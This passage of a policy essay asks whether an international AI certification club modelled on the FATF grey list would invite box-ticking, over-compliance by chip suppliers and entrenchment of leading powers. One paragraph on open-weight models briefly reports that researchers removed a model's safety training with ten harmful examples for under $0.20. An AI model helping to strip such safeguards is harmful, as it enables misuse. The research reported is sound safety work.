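Market enforcement is meant to frighten governments into fixing their problems. But in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) describe a "stigma paradox", in which a country sometimes makes superficial changes merely to get off the list.

Nigeria's case partly supports this criticism and partly answers it. By November 2024, its financial intelligence unit reported that the country was compliant or largely compliant with 37 of the 40 Recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Nigeria Remains on the Financial Action Task Force's FATF Grey List*. The FATF kept Nigeria on its grey list for almost another year, so it required more than legislation.

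Whether it got more is less clear. *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework* (Azinge-Egbiri, 2025) found three months before the delisting that many law firms had no formal policy against money laundering. Investigations and prosecutions had not led to a matching number of convictions, and judges and prosecutors lacked a shared understanding of how such cases work.

Many action plans require more investigations and prosecutions, and a government can raise those numbers quickly by opening more cases, including weak ones. But serious financial trials can take years, so convictions lag behind prosecutions. The gap in Nigeria could reflect box-ticking or a system that had only recently started to work.

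Repeat listings raise the same doubt. In Lagarda and Verastegui's record of listings since 2000, about a third of the countries appear more than once. Uganda left the list in November 2017 and was back on it by February 2020. Some of these countries may have let their reforms lapse after the pressure ended, but the FATF has also revised its standards and put more weight on results, so a country could be listed again even if its earlier reforms were genuine.

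A better test would be whether money laundering falls in listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results don't measure this. The results show that being listed hurts a country, which gives its government a motive to act, but the government could respond with either real reforms or convincing paperwork.

### Suppliers that refuse whole countries

Companies that sell AI chips, cloud computing or access to models face a choice similar to the correspondent bank's. A government can punish them for supplying a banned customer but is unlikely to punish them for turning down a lawful one.

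Some AI companies have already restricted access more than export rules required. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China and other unsupported countries from connecting their software to its models. US export rules did not generally forbid this, and Microsoft said it would keep offering OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operated.

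These cases show that AI companies will refuse to serve whole countries, but they are weak evidence of over-compliance. Anthropic cited national security among its reasons, so it had an aim beyond managing legal risk. A bank that stops serving a small country usually has no such aim.

We can only predict how suppliers would behave under the IAIO. Refusing an uncertified country would be ordinary compliance, because the trade restrictions would require it. Over-compliance would mean refusing a certified country, perhaps because its certificate was under review or because the supplier suspected local firms of reselling chips. Suppliers would probably still make the effort to serve a government that wanted a huge data centre. An order for 50 chips from a university in a small country would be easier to turn away, for the same reason that banks drop small correspondent accounts.

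Such a refusal could also do more damage than a bank's. Thousands of banks handle international payments, while only a few companies design the most advanced AI chips, so the university might find no other supplier. It could download a model that anyone can run on ordinary hardware. That model might meet its needs, but no supplier would monitor how people used it, much as nobody monitors money that moves from banks to informal channels.

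The IAIO could reduce the problem by having its members promise not to punish a supplier that made the required checks but was still deceived by a buyer. This would directly change the supplier's incentives, which the FATF's guidance to banks does not do. But a protected supplier would have less reason to look beyond the required checks, even when something about a buyer seems wrong. Whether the promise is worth making depends on how dangerous a mistaken sale would be, so it seems sensible for an order of 50 chips and much less so for one of 50,000.

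### Licences without regulators

Box-ticking could be a bigger problem in AI than in finance. A government could copy the IAIO's licensing rules into law within months, but would need much longer to hire people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe. The IAIO would test enforcement as well as laws, but Nigeria's case shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a system works.

FATF assessors can at least count convictions and seized assets. An AI regulator may go for years without a serious accident whether or not it is competent, and the number of licences it issues is almost no evidence of its skill. Assessors could test the regulator directly, for example by giving its staff a model with a hidden dangerous ability and checking whether they find it. The FATF has no real equivalent, because it can hardly test a country's banks by laundering money through them.

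The test would also have to fit the country. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* criticises the FATF for holding countries with very different needs to the same standard, and notes that action plans can be expensive to carry out. A country with no frontier developers and no large data centres has little use for a full licensing agency. If the IAIO demanded one, the government would have an incentive to set up an office mainly to pass inspections.

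## Would an AI certification club entrench the leading powers?

An idle licensing office wastes a small country's money. A trade ban could do more lasting harm, and some critics fear that international AI rules would fix the present ranking of countries in place. Applied to the IAIO, the argument would run like this:

1. The countries that found the club write standards that suit their own companies and regulators.
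2. Meeting those standards costs a small state more, relative to its resources, than a large one.
3. A state without a certificate loses access to chips, models and markets.
4. A state without these things cannot catch up in AI.
5. So the club keeps its founders in the lead.

Different people have made parts of this argument about AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access to AI models deepens poorer countries' dependence on foreign suppliers. Neither was talking about the IAIO, so applying their worries to it is an inference.

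### Whom the standards would suit

There are good reasons to suspect the founders. Trager and colleagues say that a few private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write AI standards, so the IAIO would have to draw on the companies it was meant to restrain. Companies under strict rules at home also want foreign competitors to face the same rules. This motive probably helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

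The best reply is that the IAIO's licensing rules would apply mainly to the founding countries' own companies, because hardly anyone else trains frontier models. A founding country that wanted to favour its companies would be more tempted to write weak rules than harsh ones. This is a good reply for the first few years, but a licensing threshold exempts newcomers only until their models are large enough to compete. By then, the established companies will have had years to adapt to the rules.

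Trager and colleagues suggest a board whose membership changes as capabilities spread. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves ten board seats for the countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. If the IAIO did the same, a country that reached the frontier would gain influence over the standards. This wouldn't satisfy someone who accepts the fourth premise, because a country would have to catch up before it got a seat.

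Trager and colleagues also describe a different system, used by the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. The council divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. A chamber for countries that use AI but don't build it would give them influence without requiring them to catch up with the leading powers first.

### What compliance would cost

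Much of a regulator's cost is fixed. If a licensing agency needs at least 20 specialists at $100,000 a year each, it will spend at least $2 million a year on them. That would be trivial for the United States but substantial for a country with one large data centre, where the chips might have cost $30 million.

A country could reduce this cost by accepting the IAIO's offer to monitor companies on its behalf. IAIO staff would do the technical work, and the country would impose the legal penalties. Trager and colleagues expect this to save the country the expense of setting up an agency, updating it as standards change and protecting the sensitive data it collects. If one team of 20 could cover 20 such countries, each country's share would fall to $100,000 a year.

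This kind of help has a precedent in aviation. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, the UN's aviation agency sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. France, Britain and Singapore donated training courses, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the problem.

The problem described in the second premise is the easiest to fix, provided that someone pays. But the country would rely on foreign inspectors and might never build its own expertise. Training local staff alongside the inspectors would help.

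### Losing access and catching up

A country refused chips by one member would struggle to buy them from another. Existing export control groups, such as those for missile and nuclear technology, have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from going from one member to the next until someone agrees to sell. Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI group could adopt these groups' practices. They also describe certification as necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, so a country could pass its evaluation and still be turned down for other reasons.

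One objection is that smugglers can evade controls on chips, but smuggling is a more realistic option for a wealthy company willing to break the law than for a health ministry that has to publish its accounts. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each.

International trade law also sets limits. Trager and colleagues believe the IAIO's restrictions would be lawful if they were neither arbitrary nor a disguised way of protecting domestic industry. A country that thought it had been refused certification for political reasons could complain on those grounds. However, trade treaties make a wide exception for measures a government considers necessary for its essential security.

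Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or a separate body to share safe AI technology widely. Ho and colleagues describe one such body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would buy or develop models and supply them to countries that companies serve poorly. But they also suggest offering access as a reward for joining a governance regime, which would help members but not countries that had been refused entry. Ho and colleagues add that access may not achieve much without education and infrastructure, and that it may be hard to spread powerful general-purpose models without also spreading dangerous abilities.

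Whether an excluded country could catch up depends on its target. AI of a given quality gets cheaper very quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes quotes. A country a few years behind could therefore do much that no one could do when the leaders started.

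Gomes replies that the largest savings are in running models, not training them. A country that rents a cheap foreign model still can't build one for its own languages and laws, and its data passes through a foreign company. Meanwhile, the leading countries keep advancing. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and China has about 15%.

These figures support the fourth premise, but they also weaken the case against the IAIO. Most countries could not train a frontier model even without the IAIO, so the club would not be the only cause of the gap between them and the leaders. It would most strengthen the leaders' position over middle-tier countries, which have the money and talent to compete but need imported chips. For poorer countries, the greater danger is losing access to AI, and perhaps some of their ordinary trade.

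### A country with one data centre

Imagine a lower-middle-income country with one large data centre of about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centre serves a group of hospitals, a university and a software company that adapts downloaded models to the national language. Nobody there develops frontier models. The country's AI companies earn $20 million a year abroad, and its clothing factories earn $5 billion.

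Under the version of the rules that Trager and colleagues sketched in 2023, the data centre is right at the threshold for a licence, and adding one more server could push it over. The operator would then have to follow the licence's rules on chips and unlicensed developers, protect the models it hosts from theft, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes.

The country might also need the other two kinds of licence, for large models and for the firms that train them. An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. If the university ran 1,000 of them at 40% of that speed, they would do 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the threshold for a "frontier" model, in about 29 days. The resulting model would still be far behind today's frontier.

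The 2023 examples are out of date, since developers now train their largest models with more than 100 times as much computation. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. This data centre would need more than nine months to perform that many. If the IAIO used that figure and raised the data-centre threshold to 10,000 chips, the country would have little or nothing to license.

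But it would still need a certificate. If it were refused one, it could keep its existing chips but not replace them when they failed. The hospitals could lose the American model they subscribe to, and the software company could no longer sell its translation tool in certified countries.

The import rule might also affect a clothing factory that uses the software company's model to plan how it cuts cloth. Trager and colleagues describe the rule in more than one way. In one passage it covers "relevant AI products", which would not include a shirt. Elsewhere it covers goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and an adapted local model could count as such AI. The factory could avoid the problem by renting a model from a certified country, but the export ban might prevent that. If it did, the factory would have to give up AI or risk losing its foreign customers under the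 broader rule.

Customs officers can't tell from a shirt which software was used to plan its cut, so importers would probably ask for a signed declaration. Some might buy from another country instead, as banks do when they drop customers from grey-listed countries. This is an inference from how banks behave, and clothing buyers may be less nervous. But if only 2% of orders went elsewhere, the country would lose $100 million a year, five times what its AI companies earn abroad.

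A broad supply-chain rule therefore gives the IAIO a lot of power over countries that pose very little AI risk. The founders could reduce that power by limiting the import ban to AI products and automatically certifying any country below the licensing thresholds. A frontier developer might try to move to an exempt country, but it would need a great many chips, and the IAIO could watch for them using the register of chip locations and owners that Trager and colleagues suggest as an option.

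### Chip controls without a club

The United States has already tried to ration chips by country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rest, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced national caps of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security arrangement with the United States.

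Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, so the imaginary country could have bought all the chips for its data centre. The rule would have limited countries with larger ambitions, which fits the idea that controls hold back middle-tier countries most.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because the withdrawal came so early, it is unknown whether the caps would have held anyone back.

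The episode makes the third premise more believable, since a government that controlled chips did plan to ration them. It also shows that exclusion hurts the country imposing it, which loses sales and offends allies. An IAIO certificate would at least have published criteria, whereas no country could join the 18 allies by passing an evaluation of its AI laws. But if certification is necessary and not sufficient, Washington could keep a private list alongside the IAIO's.

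*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the paper's two leaders, also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, so supporting certification doesn't commit anyone to supporting a Western club.

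### The clubs that already exist

In 2024 a UN advisory body counted which countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South (roughly, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania), had joined none. The count is good evidence that a few rich countries do most of the early drafting, but weaker evidence of entrenchment, because these initiatives were mainly statements of principle that did not reduce outsiders' trade.

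China has since organised many of the countries that such groups leave out. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South and promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

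France gathered a different group that November for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories commit to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and sharing information about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Canadian government's first list had six countries, but the call was open to new signatories, Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

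Sierra Leone's signature on the Paris Call shows that a poor country with no frontier developer can join such a group early. The companies' signatures are consistent with the worry about who writes the standards. But the Call has no certificates or trade restrictions, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Without that power, it can't shut anyone out. The danger would come later, if governments attached penalties to standards that a small group had already written.

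### Models that anyone can download

A country refused by the club would still have some access to AI. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's continued help. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Gomes calls open-weight models one of the main ways for the Global South to gain AI capacity, because someone else has already paid for the training.

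DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American chip controls, released one such model, R1, in January 2025 and claimed it rivalled the leading closed systems. The imaginary data centre could run models like this for its hospitals, so losing the American subscription would matter less. This weakens the third premise, but also the IAIO's enforcement.

A certification club could also make the world less safe. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and private copies that nobody monitors. Users can easily remove a model's safety training. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers compromised it with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They altered a closed model through OpenAI's own service, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent this.

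The IAIO might also cut off access to open-weight models. Its licences for AI models could require developers to prevent unauthorised copying, and regulators could refuse to let them publish the weights. Countries refused certification would then depend on older or smaller models, or on models made outside the club. If the import rule were broad, a factory that used a model from outside the club could still lose its export customers. The founders could avoid much of this by letting developers publish the weights of models that pass a safety evaluation.

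### Rival clubs

Both the United States and China belong to the FATF, which is one reason the effects of a listing are hard to escape. No AI body with similar powers includes both. If an American-led club refused a country, China might sell that country chips and give it models, perhaps in return for joining a Chinese-led club.

Competition between two clubs would help the refused country, at least at first. It could bargain for better terms, and neither club could entrench its founders as easily. But each club would have a reason to accept lax regulators to win members, which would defeat the purpose of certification. A country that traded heavily with both sides could face two sets of inspections, or pressure to choose. WAICO is not currently a rival certifier. According to Xinhua, its founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, which is a much milder goal than a trade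 ban.

### Starting small or starting with everyone

The main argument for a small club is speed. The literature review *International AI Institutions* points out that groups such as the G7 can often act faster because their members already agree on much. Trager and colleagues add that allies are more willing to share sensitive information. They also think a credible plan for a small club could help bring about a larger agreement, because reluctant countries would know the others could go ahead without them.

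Proponents of a club acknowledge that it would have less legitimacy with outsiders, who might then ignore its standards. Ho and colleagues warn that other countries may be harder to enlist later.

Countries can negotiate a broad agreement quickly. In late 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to agree on the convention that created the UN's aviation agency, but it did not take effect until 1947, and the Soviet Union stayed out until 1970. Trager and colleagues think the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation, so an AI agreement may be harder to reach.

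A universal body would also take more work to start. If one evaluation took eight people six months, certifying ten founders would take 40 person-years, and certifying all 193 UN members would take 772. A small club avoids most of that work at first, but it leaves 183 countries without certificates, all of which would face the trade restrictions if these began immediately.

The founders could combine designs. Trager and colleagues note that a global minimum standard could exist alongside stricter rules among allies. A small group could write and test the first standards within a year or two, while other countries had a vote on the minimum standard that applied to them. The club could delay trade restrictions until it had offered each country an evaluation and help to pass it. This would weaken the early pressure to join, but the club could still act quickly against a country hosting a dangerous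 frontier project.
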